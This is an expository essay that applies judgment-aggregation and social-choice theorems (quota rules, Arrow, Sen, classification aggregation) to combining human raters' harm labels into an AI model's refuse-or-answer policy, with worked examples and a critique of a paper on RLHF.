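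In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove that a sequential rule gives the same result in every order if and only if its thresholds, applied to all the questions at once, satisfy the relevant rationality conditions. A developer can therefore make the order irrelevant only by choosing thresholds that would avoid contradictions even without a sequence.

### Requiring more than a majority

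Another option is to require more votes for every judgment, whether positive or negative. With a quota of five out of seven, capability and intent still pass. "Refuse" has three votes and "answer" has four, so neither passes. This leaves the verdict undecided and removes the contradiction.

The same approach works for any policy if the quota is high enough. Let *k* be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda. If each judgment needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the raters, the collective judgments are always consistent.

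To prove this, suppose the collective accepted a contradictory set. That set would contain a minimal inconsistent set with at most *k* members. More than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the raters accepted each member, so fewer than 1/*k* rejected it. The total number of rejections across these members is therefore less than the number of raters. So at least one rater rejected none of the members and accepted all of them, which is impossible because every rater is consistent.

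The seven raters' policy has *k* = 3, so the quota must exceed two thirds, and five of seven (about 71%) is enough. Endriss adds that no lower uniform quota is always safe. With 30 raters and *k* = 3, a quota of 21 is always safe but a quota of 20 is not. The mixed policy from the previous section, which requires refusal for capability with intent or for unlawful content, also has *k* = 3. A quota of five out of seven is therefore safe for it too, even though every complete, independent and unanimous rule for that policy is a dictatorship. Longer lists of joint criteria need higher quotas. If refusal requires five criteria together, seven raters need a quota of six, and if it requires six criteria, they must be unanimous.

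This rule gives up completeness and *deductive closure*, the requirement that the collective accept whatever follows from its other judgments. Here the collective accepts capability and intent but not the refusal they imply. The model must still either answer or refuse. If an open verdict means "answer", the original contradiction returns. If the developer infers "refuse" from the two criteria, the judgments are consistent, but the verdict then depends on votes about other questions, which violates independence. The inference also doesn't help when every vote is 4–3, since no criterion passes or fails.

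According to List, giving up completeness while keeping deductive closure leaves only *oligarchies* on the agendas where the earlier theorems leave only dictatorships. In an oligarchy, the collective accepts a judgment exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it. If all raters are to count equally, the group must include everybody, so a single dissenter can leave any question open.

A developer can do better by setting different quotas for different questions. For each minimal inconsistent set, Dietrich and List require the quotas of its members to add up to more than *n*(*m* − 1), where *n* is the number of raters and *m* is the size of the set. With seven raters, the quotas for "capability", "intent" and "answer" must total more than 14. If "refuse" and "answer" each need four votes, there is always a verdict. The developer can then require six votes to accept a criterion and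 four to reject it. The three quotas then total 16, and the inequality also holds for every other minimal inconsistent set.

Under these quotas, the model answers the request the seven raters judged, and both criteria remain undecided. This resembles the conclusion-based rule, except that a criterion is also recorded as met when nearly everyone agrees that it is. The model can still refuse a request on a 4–3 vote without an agreed reason. If the developer also wants the criteria settled every time, the only option left is the previous section's requirement of full agreement.

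### The closest consistent judgments

Instead of giving some questions priority, a developer can look for the consistent set of judgments that disagrees least with the raters. The usual measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of questions on which two sets of judgments differ. For the seven raters, only four sets of judgments fit the policy:

| Candidate | Distance from each of the three who accept both | Distance from each of the two who accept only C | Distance from each of the two who accept only I | Total |
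|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, intent, refuse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Capability, no intent, answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| No capability, intent, answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| No capability, no intent, answer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

The first candidate has the smallest total, so the model refuses. The contradictory majority judgments would have a total of 7, and reversing any majority adds its margin to that total. Reversing the 4–3 vote on the verdict adds 1, while reversing either 5–2 vote adds 3, so the rule overturns the closest vote in this case. If the majority judgments are already consistent, the rule returns them unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*).

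The result is not always unique. In the court case with three judges, every majority is 2–1, and three of the four candidates tie. Related rules tie more often. The *minimax* rule minimizes the distance from the most dissatisfied rater. For the seven raters, the first three candidates all have a maximum distance of 2, so they tie. The same three tie under the *Slater* rule, which selects the consistent set closest to the majority judgments and ignores the size of each majority.

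The distance-based rule can also disagree with the premise-based rule. Suppose two raters accept both criteria, two accept only capability, and three accept only intent. Capability passes 4–3, intent passes 5–2, and refusal fails 5–2. The premise-based rule makes the model refuse. The distance-based rule reverses the close vote on capability, so the model answers. That seems better when five of seven raters want an answer.

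However, this result depends on how the developer measures disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins that Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. If two raters both find intent but disagree about capability, their verdicts must differ too under the policy, so the distance is 2 although they differ on one point. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set of judgments into the other. Under the seven raters' policy, that is the number of criteria on which two raters differ. At least for a policy this simple, minimizing the total then amounts to the premise-based rule, a majority vote on each criterion, so the model refuses in the second example as well.

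Both rules give up independence, as a small change to the original example shows. Suppose the two raters who found only capability now find neither criterion. They still vote to answer, so the votes on the verdict stay the same. But capability now fails 4–3, so under both rules the model answers instead of refusing. A developer may find this reasonable, since the raters' reasons have changed, but it means that nobody can audit a verdict by looking only at the votes on it.

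Finding the closest consistent set can also be computationally hard. Endriss reports that the problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of queries to an oracle for NP-complete problems. Quota rules take only polynomial time, as does the premise-based rule when raters vote on basic criteria. The hardness result describes the worst case and matters little for a short policy. Twenty unlinked criteria give about a million candidates, which a computer can check quickly. It matters more if the developer wants to combine caps and other links across thousands of prompts.

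The *average-voter* rule reduces the work by considering only the sets of judgments that raters submitted and picking the one closest to all the others. For the seven raters, it also leads to a refusal. A further advantage is that at least one rater holds the collective view and could explain it.

### One flag, seven flags, or a policy team

Under the all-flag rule, which requires full agreement, the model answers in the seven-rater example, as the previous section showed. Under the any-flag rule, where one vote is enough, the collective accepts both criteria and the model refuses. That result fits the policy in this case, but any-flag labels can contradict a policy that joins its criteria with "and".

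Both rules give up systematicity, and with seven raters, each reduces one kind of error by greatly increasing the other. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the model answers 92% of harmful requests under the all-flag rule and refuses 92% of harmless ones under the any-flag rule.

If half of all requests are harmful and each rater is 70% accurate, a request that one rater flags and six pass is harmless with odds of about 69 to 1. Refusing it makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 69 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the raters are 90% accurate, the figure rises to about 59,000, because their six passes are stronger evidence that the request is harmless. A developer may accept even that ratio for instructions that could help someone cause mass casualties, but it seems far too high for rude jokes. The calculation assumes that the raters are equally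 competent, and one flag deserves more weight if it comes from the only rater who recognizes a precursor chemical.

Many developers also let a policy team overrule the raters. If the team counts as a rater and its judgment always prevails, the procedure is formally a dictatorship. The output for the seven raters is then the team's own judgment, which will be consistent if the team is but may have no connection with the raters' labels.

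The formal term does not settle whether overruling raters is wrong. Doing so is easiest to defend when a question has a correct answer and the team is better placed to find it, as with whether a chemical synthesis would work. A majority of seven independent raters who are each 70% accurate is right about 87% of the time, so a specialist who is right more often than that should overrule them if only one judgment can be used. The team also has good grounds to decide when raters disagree about what a clause means, because it wrote the clause and can say what it intended.

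The team's claim to decide is weakest when the raters understand the policy and agree on the facts but hold different values. Expertise in chemistry or law does not determine how much risk other people should accept. The team may still have to decide, since somebody has to answer for the product, but it should then present the result as its own decision and not as a finding from the labels.

A milder arrangement lets the team decide only the questions on which raters split. This avoids dictatorship, but contradictions can return if the team intervenes one question at a time. Suppose one rater finds both capability and intent, another finds only capability, and the team finds only intent. The raters' shared judgment on capability stands. They split on intent and on the verdict, so the team decides both, ruling that there is intent and that the model should answer. The combined judgment is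 then that the request gives capability and shows intent, and that the model should answer. To avoid this, the team has to rule on the whole case whenever it intervenes.

### Raters on one scale of severity

All these rules have to work for every profile, but ordinary majority voting may be enough if raters' judgments follow a certain pattern. One such pattern is List's *unidimensional alignment*, in which the raters can be ordered in a line so that, for every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no.

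Severity is the natural example for harm labels. Suppose every prompt has a severity from 1 to 10, and each of seven raters refuses everything at or above a personal threshold. Their thresholds are 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Three raters would refuse a prompt of severity 5, and four would refuse one of severity 6. The majority therefore refuses everything from 6 upwards, which is the middle rater's policy.

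This is why majority voting is safe under alignment. With an odd number of raters, any majority on one side of the line includes the middle rater, so the majority's judgments match that rater's. They are consistent because the middle rater is consistent, and they obey any cap on refusals that every rater obeys. In the earlier example of a cap, three raters each refused a different two of three prompts. That cannot happen if they agree on which prompts are more severe, because each would refuse the two most severe.

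The seven raters with two criteria cannot line up in this way. The two who deny capability, the two who deny intent and the three who want a refusal form three separate groups, and each group would need its own end of the line, which has only two.

A weaker condition, *value restriction*, is also enough. It requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two judgments that no rater accepts together. Suppose no rater finds intent without also finding capability. Then nobody accepts both "intent" and "answer", and the majority cannot accept both either, because any two majorities share a rater. A developer could encourage this pattern by telling raters to judge intent only if they have found capability, and to record "no intent" otherwise. But this changes what the intent criterion means and hides malicious intent when the user asks for something harmless.

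Relying on alignment gives up unrestricted domain. The developer has no guarantee about what happens when raters' judgments aren't aligned, which could easily occur across different kinds of harm. For example, one rater may be strict about drugs and relaxed about hacking, while another is the reverse. List treats alignment as an empirical matter and mentions the suggestion that discussion can bring people's judgments closer to it. Endriss finds such restrictions less intuitive than the corresponding restrictions on preferences.

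### Raters who misreport a criterion

When the two raters switched from "capability only" to "neither", the model's verdict changed even though their own verdicts stayed the same. They could have submitted "neither" while still believing "capability only", so a rule that gives up independence may give raters a reason to submit false labels.

Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a rater who disagrees with the collective answer to some question can change it to their own by submitting false judgments. They prove that a rule that has to work for every profile of judgments is not manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic. The "if" part holds because, under independence, lying about other questions cannot change the answer to this one. Lying about this question cannot help either, under monotonicity, because it takes support away from the answer the rater wants.

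In their paper on quotas, Dietrich and List show that quota rules are exactly the rules that are independent and monotonic, treat raters equally, and can accept or reject each judgment. A developer who wants to treat raters equally and leave no opportunity for false labeling must therefore set the number of votes needed to accept each judgment. When criteria are linked, the quotas may leave some questions open. If they have to settle every question, the only consistent option may be the all-flag rule, and mixed policies may have no consistent option.

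One rater can sometimes change the verdict by misreporting a judgment. In the second split, two raters accept both criteria, two accept only capability, and three accept only intent. Under the premise-based rule, the model refuses, because capability passes 4–3 and intent passes 5–2. One of the raters who accepts only capability thinks the model should answer. If that rater falsely reports "no capability", capability fails 3–4 and the model answers.

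Whether the rater has a reason to do this depends on what the rater wants. Dietrich and List distinguish "outcome-oriented" people, who care only about the conclusion, from "reason-oriented" people, who care about the criteria. The premise-based rule is strategy-proof for reason-oriented people. But an outcome-oriented rater who wants an answer does best to deny every criterion, and one who wants a refusal does best to accept them all. If all seven original raters do this, each criterion gets three votes and the model answers, just as it would if they had voted on the verdict. Dietrich and List prove in general that the two rules produce the same verdict in equilibrium when people are outcome-oriented.

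The developer's dataset would also record that most raters found neither capability nor intent, although five of the seven found capability and five found intent. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the wrong criteria. The conclusion-based rule avoids this problem because raters aren't asked about the criteria.

A rater who wants to agree with the collective on as many questions as possible can also benefit from misreporting. Endriss gives an example with three criteria and two conclusions in which a judge falsely accepts one criterion. The collective then accepts that criterion, against the judge's real view, but matches the judge's view on both conclusions, so the judge disagrees with it on three questions instead of four. Endriss also reports that deciding whether such a lie can succeed under the premise-based rule is NP-complete. That offers little protection in practice,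 since a rater with two or three criteria and a rough idea of the other votes can work it out by hand.

How much strategic misreporting matters depends on who the raters are. Paid annotators probably don't know how the developer combines their labels, and may not care what the model does. Members of a stakeholder panel who know the rule and feel strongly about the outcome have the opportunity and the motive to misreport their judgments.

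### The rules side by side

| Rule | Output for the seven raters | Axiom weakened | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on every question | Capability, intent, answer | Collective rationality | The labels contradict the policy |
| Premise-based | Capability, intent, refuse | Independence, systematicity | The model refuses although most raters want an answer |
| Conclusion-based | Answer, with both criteria open | Completeness | The developer has no agreed reason to give users |
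| Fixed priority order | Refuse if the verdict comes last, otherwise answer | Independence | Whoever sets the order can choose the verdict |
| Five votes of seven | Capability and intent, with the verdict open | Completeness, deductive closure | Contested prompts get no verdict |
| Distance-based | Capability, intent, refuse | Independence | Ties, and results that depend on the measure of distance |
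| All-flag | No capability, no intent, answer | Systematicity | One rater can block a refusal |
| Any-flag | Capability, intent, refuse | Systematicity, and consistency if the policy uses "and" | One rater can force a refusal |
| Policy team decides | The team's own judgments | Anonymity, non-dictatorship | The raters' values have no effect |
| Majority among aligned raters | None, because these raters do not line up | Unrestricted domain | Contradictions return when the pattern fails |

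## Theorems on rankings, grades and harm categories

A yes/no label is often too coarse. A model can refuse a request, answer it in full, or answer without the dangerous details, so raters may rank these three responses. They may also grade a prompt's harm on a scale, or sort prompts into categories such as fraud and self-harm. Rankings and categories each have an impossibility theorem similar to the ones for linked judgments. Grades avoid this kind of impossibility only under a strong assumption about what the numbers mean.

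### Three treatments and a cycle

Suppose three raters rank refusal (R), a partial answer (P) and a full answer (F) as responses to a question about the toxic dose of a common painkiller.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | R | P | F |
| Moderate | P | F | R |
| All-or-nothing | F | R | P |

Two of the three raters prefer R to P, two prefer P to F, and two prefer F to R. The majority ranking is therefore circular, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Whichever treatment the developer picks, there is another that two of the raters prefer to it. The paradox has the same source as the contradictions between yes/no labels, because "R over P", "P over F" and "F over R" form a minimal inconsistent set of three.

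A developer could hold a vote between two treatments and then put the winner against the third, but the result depends on the order, as it does with linked questions. F wins if the first vote is R against P, R wins if it is P against F, and P wins if it is F against R.

If raters chose at random among the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle would occur about 6% of the time with three raters and about 9% of the time with a very large pool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cycles become more likely with more options, but that even small systematic departures from randomness can make them much rarer.

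### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting on pairs. He set five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule accepts every combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- **Ordering:** the collective ranking is also complete and transitive, so if it puts R above P and P above F, it puts R above F.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if every rater strictly prefers one treatment to another, so does the collective.
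- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two treatments depends only on how raters rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no rater whose strict preferences always become the collective's.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are two or more raters and three or more options. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except ordering.

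*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) begins one proof with the case where every rater ranks P either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put P first or last, even if the raters are evenly split. Suppose instead that it put R at least level with P, and P at least level with F. If every rater then moved F above R, nobody's comparison of P with R or F would change, because each rater would still have P first or last. By independence, the collective ranking would keep R at least level with P and P at least level with F, so by transitivity it would keep R at least level with F. But every rater would now prefer F to R, so the Pareto principle would require the collective ranking to put F above R.

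In the next step, every rater starts with P last, so P is also last in the collective ranking. The raters then move P to first place one at a time. Once all of them have done so, P is first in the collective ranking. It can never be in the middle, so it must jump from last to first when one particular rater, K, moves it.

K controls the choice between R and F. Suppose K ranks R first, P second and F last. The raters who moved before K rank P first, those after K rank it last, and all of them rank R and F however they like. Every rater orders R and P as they did just before K's move, when P was collectively last, so the collective ranking puts R above P. Every rater orders P and F as they did just after the move, when P was collectively first, so the collective ranking puts P above F. It must therefore put R above F, however the other raters rank those two. The same argument with R and F swapped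 shows that K can also force F above R.

Repeating the argument with another option in place of P gives a dictator over each remaining pair. That dictator must be K, because K's move changed the collective ranking of P against both R and F.

Most familiar voting rules give up independence and satisfy the other conditions in Arrow's theorem. Under plurality, for example, raters name only their favorite treatment, and the one named most often wins. Suppose 34% of raters rank the treatments R, P, F, another 33% rank them P, F, R, and the remaining 33% F, P, R. Refusal wins, although 66% of raters prefer a partial answer to it. The Borda count also gives up independence, but it uses each rater's whole ranking.

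Relaxing the ordering condition helps less. Allan Gibbard proved that if only strict preferences must be transitive, the remaining rules are oligarchies, in which every member of some fixed group can block a strict collective preference.

### The all-or-nothing rater

Unrestricted domain is the other condition a developer might give up, since the three treatments have a natural order from telling the user nothing (R) to telling the user everything (F). A set of rankings is *single-peaked* along such an order if each rater has a favorite and likes the other treatments less the further they lie from it in either direction. The cautious and moderate raters fit this pattern, but the all-or-nothing rater doesn't, because they rank P last even though it lies between R and F. That ranking may be reasonable, since half an explanation of toxic doses could be more dangerous than a full one or none.

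Putting the treatments in a different order doesn't help. Whichever one goes in the middle, one of the three raters ranks it last.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle. With an odd number of raters, the favorite of the median rater beats every other option. If the all-or-nothing rater switched to F, P, R, the three favorites would be R, P and F, and P would beat each of the others 2–1. Single-peakedness does for rankings what unidimensional alignment does for yes/no labels, but it orders the options instead of the raters. Hervé Moulin later showed that choosing the median favorite gives raters no reason to misreport, provided their true rankings are single-peaked.

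A few all-or-nothing raters don't necessarily cause a cycle. If they make up 10% of the pool and everyone else has either the cautious or the moderate ranking, a cycle arises only when each of those two groups makes up between 40% and 50% of the pool. Discussion may also help prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions polls that recorded people's rankings before and after deliberation, and the results were consistent with deliberation making rankings more single-peaked.

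### Grades on a harm scale

Instead of collecting rankings, a developer could ask raters for a harm grade from 0 to 100 and have the model refuse any prompt with a collective grade of 50 or more. Suppose five raters think a prompt deserves 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60. The mean and the median are both 45, so the model answers. If the rater who thinks it deserves 60 reports 100 to force a refusal, the mean rises to 53 and the model refuses, but the median is still 45. The median stays at 45 even if the rater who thinks it deserves 50 also reports 100. Either rater could move the median only by reporting less than 45, which would lower it.

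Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, call a rule *strategy-proof in grading* if a rater whose grade is above the collective grade cannot raise the collective grade by changing their own, and a rater whose grade is below cannot lower it. Among rules that meet their basic conditions, including equal treatment of raters, unanimity and independence, the only strategy-proof ones take the *k*th highest grade for some fixed *k*. With a refusal threshold, the model refuses when at least *k* raters give grades that reach the threshold. Taking the highest grade gives the any-flag rule, the lowest gives the all-flag rule, and the median gives a majority vote on whether harm reaches 50.

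This protection applies to raters who want the collective grade to be close to their own. It can fail when the developer uses grades to choose between responses. Suppose the developer picks the response with the lower median grade. Response A has grades of 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60, and response B has a median of 47. A's median is 45, so the developer picks A. The rater who gave A 45 may think B is less harmful and raise A's grade to 100. A's median then becomes 50, and the developer picks B.

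The median also discards information that may matter. If two chemists recognize a dangerous precursor and grade a prompt 95 while three other raters grade it 25, the mean is 53 but the median is 25. The mean is better if the chemists are right and worse if they are exaggerating, but you can't tell which is true from the five grades alone.

Averaging also assumes that a step on the scale means the same amount of harm to every rater. Suppose one rater gives response A 20 and response B 60, while two others each give A 50 and B 40. The means are 40 for A and 47 for B, so A counts as less harmful. If the first rater has the same opinion but avoids extreme numbers and gives 40 and 50 instead, the means become 47 and 43, and B counts as less harmful. The medians are 50 for A and 40 for B in both cases.

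Applying a fixed threshold requires a stronger assumption than ranking prompts by their mean grades. If one rater adds 20 to every grade, the order of the means doesn't change, but some means may cross 50. A developer who has the model refuse prompts when their mean grade reaches 50 therefore assumes that one rater's 70 equals another's.

Verbal scales make the problem more obvious. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, points out that grades such as "good" and "fair" have an order, but adding or averaging them is meaningless. The same applies to a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Suppose one prompt gets the grades 1, 1 and 4, and another gets 2, 2 and 3. The second has the higher mean, but the first would if the developer coded the top grade as 10 instead of 4. The second has the higher median under either coding.

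Using the median still requires raters to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Balinski and Laraki interpret Arrow's theorem as showing that groups cannot make consistent decisions without such a common language. Grades avoid the theorem because they carry information that rankings leave out, but that information is useful only if raters share the language. *Grading in Groups* (2016) argues that when people have different thresholds for a grade, the combined grades often fail to reflect the group's opinion, and that under certain conditions Arrow's theorem applies again. Developers who collect grades therefore have good reason to give raters worked examples of each grade.

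### Sorting prompts into categories

Suppose three raters sort four prompts into three harm categories, and each rater uses every category.

| Rater | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | fraud | violence | self-harm | violence |
| Ben | violence | fraud | self-harm | violence |
| Chloe | violence | violence | fraud | self-harm |
| *Majority* | violence | violence | self-harm | violence |

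Majority voting puts no prompts under fraud, although each rater put one there. This is a problem if, for example, the developer needs a test set that covers every category.

Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, prove that any rule for combining raters' classifications that satisfies unanimity and independence is a dictatorship. Independence means that the category of an object, here a prompt, depends only on how raters classify that object. The theorem assumes at least three categories and at least as many objects as categories. Each rater and the collective must put every object in exactly one category and leave no category empty, and the rule must accept every profile of such classifications.

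Their proof first shows that a prompt cannot end up in a category that no rater chose for it. Suppose some raters put prompt 1 under violence and the rest put it under self-harm, but the collective puts it under fraud. By independence, it stays there however raters classify the other prompts. Now let those who chose violence put prompt 2 under self-harm, let the rest put it under violence, and let everybody put all remaining prompts under fraud. By unanimity, the remaining prompts join prompt 1 under fraud. Only prompt 2 is left to fill both violence and self-harm, but it can go in only one category. The proof then narrows the groups that can decide a prompt's category to a single rater, much as the proof for mixed policies does.

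The ban on empty categories is the questionable condition for harm labels. Maniquet and Mongin defend it with the example of astronomers sorting a large set of celestial bodies into established types. But a batch of user prompts may contain no fraud, and if categories can stay empty, the developer can use the most popular category for each prompt. In larger batches, every category will usually be filled anyway. If each of 30 prompts were equally likely to land in any of three categories, independently of the others, at least one category would be empty about once in 64,000 batches.

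Later results make the theorem harder to avoid in theory. *Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) replaces unanimity with the weaker condition that each object can end up in any category under some profile, and shows that the rule is still essentially a dictatorship. The proof also covers two categories, such as harmful and harmless, unless there are only two objects. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) obtains similar results for rules that fill every category with high enough probability rather than always, provided that the rules are far from constant. In practice, if a batch leaves a category empty, which is rare, a developer can review the prompts closest to that category, giving up independence only for that batch.

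A rule can also give a prompt more than one label, which suits harm categories because a request can involve both fraud and violence. Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, study rules that take one label from each rater but may output several. Besides independence, they require that at least one rater proposed each accepted label, and that at least one of its supporters can secure it whatever the others report. If all raters count equally, the only such rule accepts every label that anyone proposes. In the example, prompt 1 would count as both fraud and violence, and the fraud category would no longer be empty. However, a single careless rater could add a wrong label, largely because the second condition lets one supporter secure a label. A developer who wants two supporters for each label would reject that condition.

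Another compromise is to use soft labels, which let an object belong to several categories by degrees. *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation* (2024) shows that weighted averages of these labels satisfy independence and unanimity without a dictator. Prompt 1 would be two-thirds violence and one-third fraud. The fraud shares of the four prompts would add up to one prompt, as they do for each rater. If raters report the degrees themselves, the averages depend on the raters using the same scale.

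### Who may read a book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that "nosy" preferences like those of content raters can make individual rights conflict with the Pareto principle. His example concerns two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it.

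Suppose Lewd and Prude each have the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Lewd would choose to read it, so the rule must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude would choose not to, so it must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle completes a cycle. Sen proved more generally that no rule can accept all profiles, avoid cycles, satisfy the weak Pareto principle, and let at least two people each decide the ranking of one pair of options. The proof doesn't assume independence or full transitivity.

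A developer would face the same conflict if it let adults choose whether their own assistant discusses explicit fiction while also trying to satisfy everyone's preferences about other people's assistants. One response is to ignore "meddlesome" preferences about other people's private choices, which removes the conflict in Sen's example. That seems reasonable for novels but not for weapons, where the answer one user receives can lead to someone else being harmed. Other critics argue that Sen's condition is a poor model of rights.

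### Mishra's argument about feedback-trained models

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies both theorems to RLHF by treating raters as voters who rank a model's possible outputs. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating raters equally. Sen's theorem leads Mishra to conclude that a democratic method cannot let more than one rater encode private ethical preferences, so "universal" alignment through RLHF is impossible.

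Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that must turn every possible set of rankings into one collective ranking, and no such rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions. A rule can still treat raters equally, as plurality and the Borda count do. RLHF also need not make one rater a dictator. A reward model gives each output a score, and scores cannot form a cycle. However, RLHF can violate Arrow's independence condition, because the score of one output may depend on how raters compared others.

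Mishra's example makes a weaker point, that voting rules can disagree. 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins under plurality with 45%, and majority voting on pairs produces a cycle, since 55% prefer output 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Mishra instead reports that plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. A runoff between the two outputs with the most first-place rankings would select output 1. The developer has to choose a rule, but the example gives no reason to think that every choice is unacceptable.

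Under Arrow's theorem, a rule fails if it violates one condition on a single profile of raters' rankings, however unlikely, so a rule that fails may still work well in practice. For example, majority voting with a published way to break cycles, such as choosing the most cautious treatment in the cycle, could serve a developer well if cycles are rare.

A more basic problem with the argument from Sen is that Mishra's example does not produce Sen's paradox. In the example, two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (output 1), that it is not (output 2), and that the matter is complicated (output 3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide both between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, which gives the ranking 2, 3, 1. This ranking contains no cycle and agrees with the only preference the raters share, for output 3 over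 output 1. The paradox would arise if B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, with A deciding between 1 and 3 and B between 2 and 3.

It is also unclear why either rater should have a *right* to decide what a shared model tells everybody about a party. Sen's rights cover matters private to one person, so they fit a user's own settings better. His theorem shows only that some preference profiles create a conflict. Mishra further claims that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but this does not follow, since raters and users might all agree.

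Mishra concludes from the argument that developers should disclose their voting rule and build models for narrower groups of users. Disclosure makes sense because different rules can produce different outputs from the same rankings. Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more, so narrower groups help only if their members agree more, or at least disagree along a single dimension.

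## Theorems on large and unbounded sets of prompts

The theorems so far assume a fixed list of questions that every rater answers, but users can send a deployed model any prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that feedback has to generalize from the responses raters saw to new ones, from labelled prompts to unlabelled ones, and from the sampled raters to a wider population.

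A trained model can fill the gap because the same parameters govern every prompt. When training changes how the model treats one prompt, it usually changes how it treats others too. The developer therefore chooses from a restricted class of policies, in which the treatment of one prompt limits how others can be treated. For example, a weak classifier that cannot distinguish "how do I kill a Python process" from "how do I kill a python" has to treat them alike, even if every rater wants the model to answer the programming question and refuse the one about the snake. The same limitation lets a few labels determine how the model treats many prompts.

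### From a small set of prompts to a larger one

Suppose a theorem proves that every acceptable rule for some finite agenda X is a dictatorship. A rule that satisfies independence can't do better by covering a much larger agenda Y that contains X.

This is because any such rule for Y gives a rule for X. Given a profile of judgments on X, we extend each rater's judgments to the rest of Y in any consistent way, apply the rule for Y, and keep only the collective judgments on X. The choice of extension doesn't affect the result because, by independence, the collective judgment on each question in X depends only on the votes on that question. The rule for X inherits independence and unanimity from the rule for Y, and its results are complete and consistent because they are part of a complete and consistent set. The theorem about X therefore applies to it.

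The argument works only if every consistent set of judgments on X can be extended to a complete and consistent set on Y. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) states that consistent judgments on part of an agenda can always be extended in this way. But the argument also requires that the developer add no new restrictions on X when enlarging the agenda. If two prompts are unrelated in X but the wider policy has to treat them the same way, some judgments that were allowed on X can no longer be extended, and the impossibility may disappear.

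The List–Pettit theorem carries over in full to any agenda, even an infinite one, that contains two independent criteria and their conjunction.

The theorems about dictatorship carry over in a weaker form, because they give a dictator on X but not necessarily on the rest of Y. Suppose every prompt has its own copy of the mixed policy, which requires refusal if capability and intent are both present or if the content is unlawful. Each prompt must then have a dictator, but different prompts can have different dictators. A developer who splits unlinked prompts among raters and copies the assigned rater's answers on each one satisfies independence, unanimity and collective rationality for any number of prompts, and no rater dictates the whole policy. But if two prompts share a criterion, such as whether the user has shown intent earlier in the conversation, the same rater must decide both, because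 two dictators could disagree about that criterion.

Nothing carries over for rules that don't satisfy independence, such as the premise-based and distance-based rules, because their results on X can depend on votes on items outside X.

A large set of prompts can also produce contradictions that don't appear in any finite part of it. Suppose the model may refuse at most 1% of its traffic, and each individual prompt has a negligible share. Regions A, B and C each make up 0.5% of traffic. One rater refuses A and B, another A and C, and a third B and C, so each rater refuses exactly 1%. Two of the three raters refuse each region, so the majority refuses 1.5% of traffic and exceeds the cap. With more raters, the majority's refusals can approach 2%. Yet no finite list of refusals breaks the cap, so a developer who checked the labels for consistency one batch at a time would never find a problem.

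### More options and more raters

*Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) states a version of Arrow's theorem for a finite set of voters and three or more options, even infinitely many. The proof finds the dictator by narrowing down groups of voters, so the theorem still holds when options are added.

A developer could treat whole policies as the options. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a theorem about learning algorithms that choose from a possibly infinite class of models, using each model's error rate on at least three sources of data. Each source could be an individual person. The algorithm should prefer a model that does better on every source, and its choice should depend only on how the models rank on each source. Rescaling one source's error rates should not change the choice. Muandet shows that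 the only algorithms that meet these conditions minimize the error on a single source and ignore the rest.

Muandet's conditions are demanding because they forbid comparing the size of one source's errors with another's. Suppose the sources are three raters, who disagree with policy A on 10%, 10% and 30% of prompts, and with policy B on 11%, 11% and 10%. The average is 16.7% for A and 10.7% for B, so a developer who counts mismatched labels picks B. If the third rater disagreed with A on only 11% of prompts, every rater would still rank the two policies as before, but A's average would fall to 10.3% and the developer would pick A. The conditions don't allow the choice to change when every rater's ranking stays the same. Giving up the conditions seems reasonable here because mismatched labels are a common unit, although some mismatches matter much more than others.

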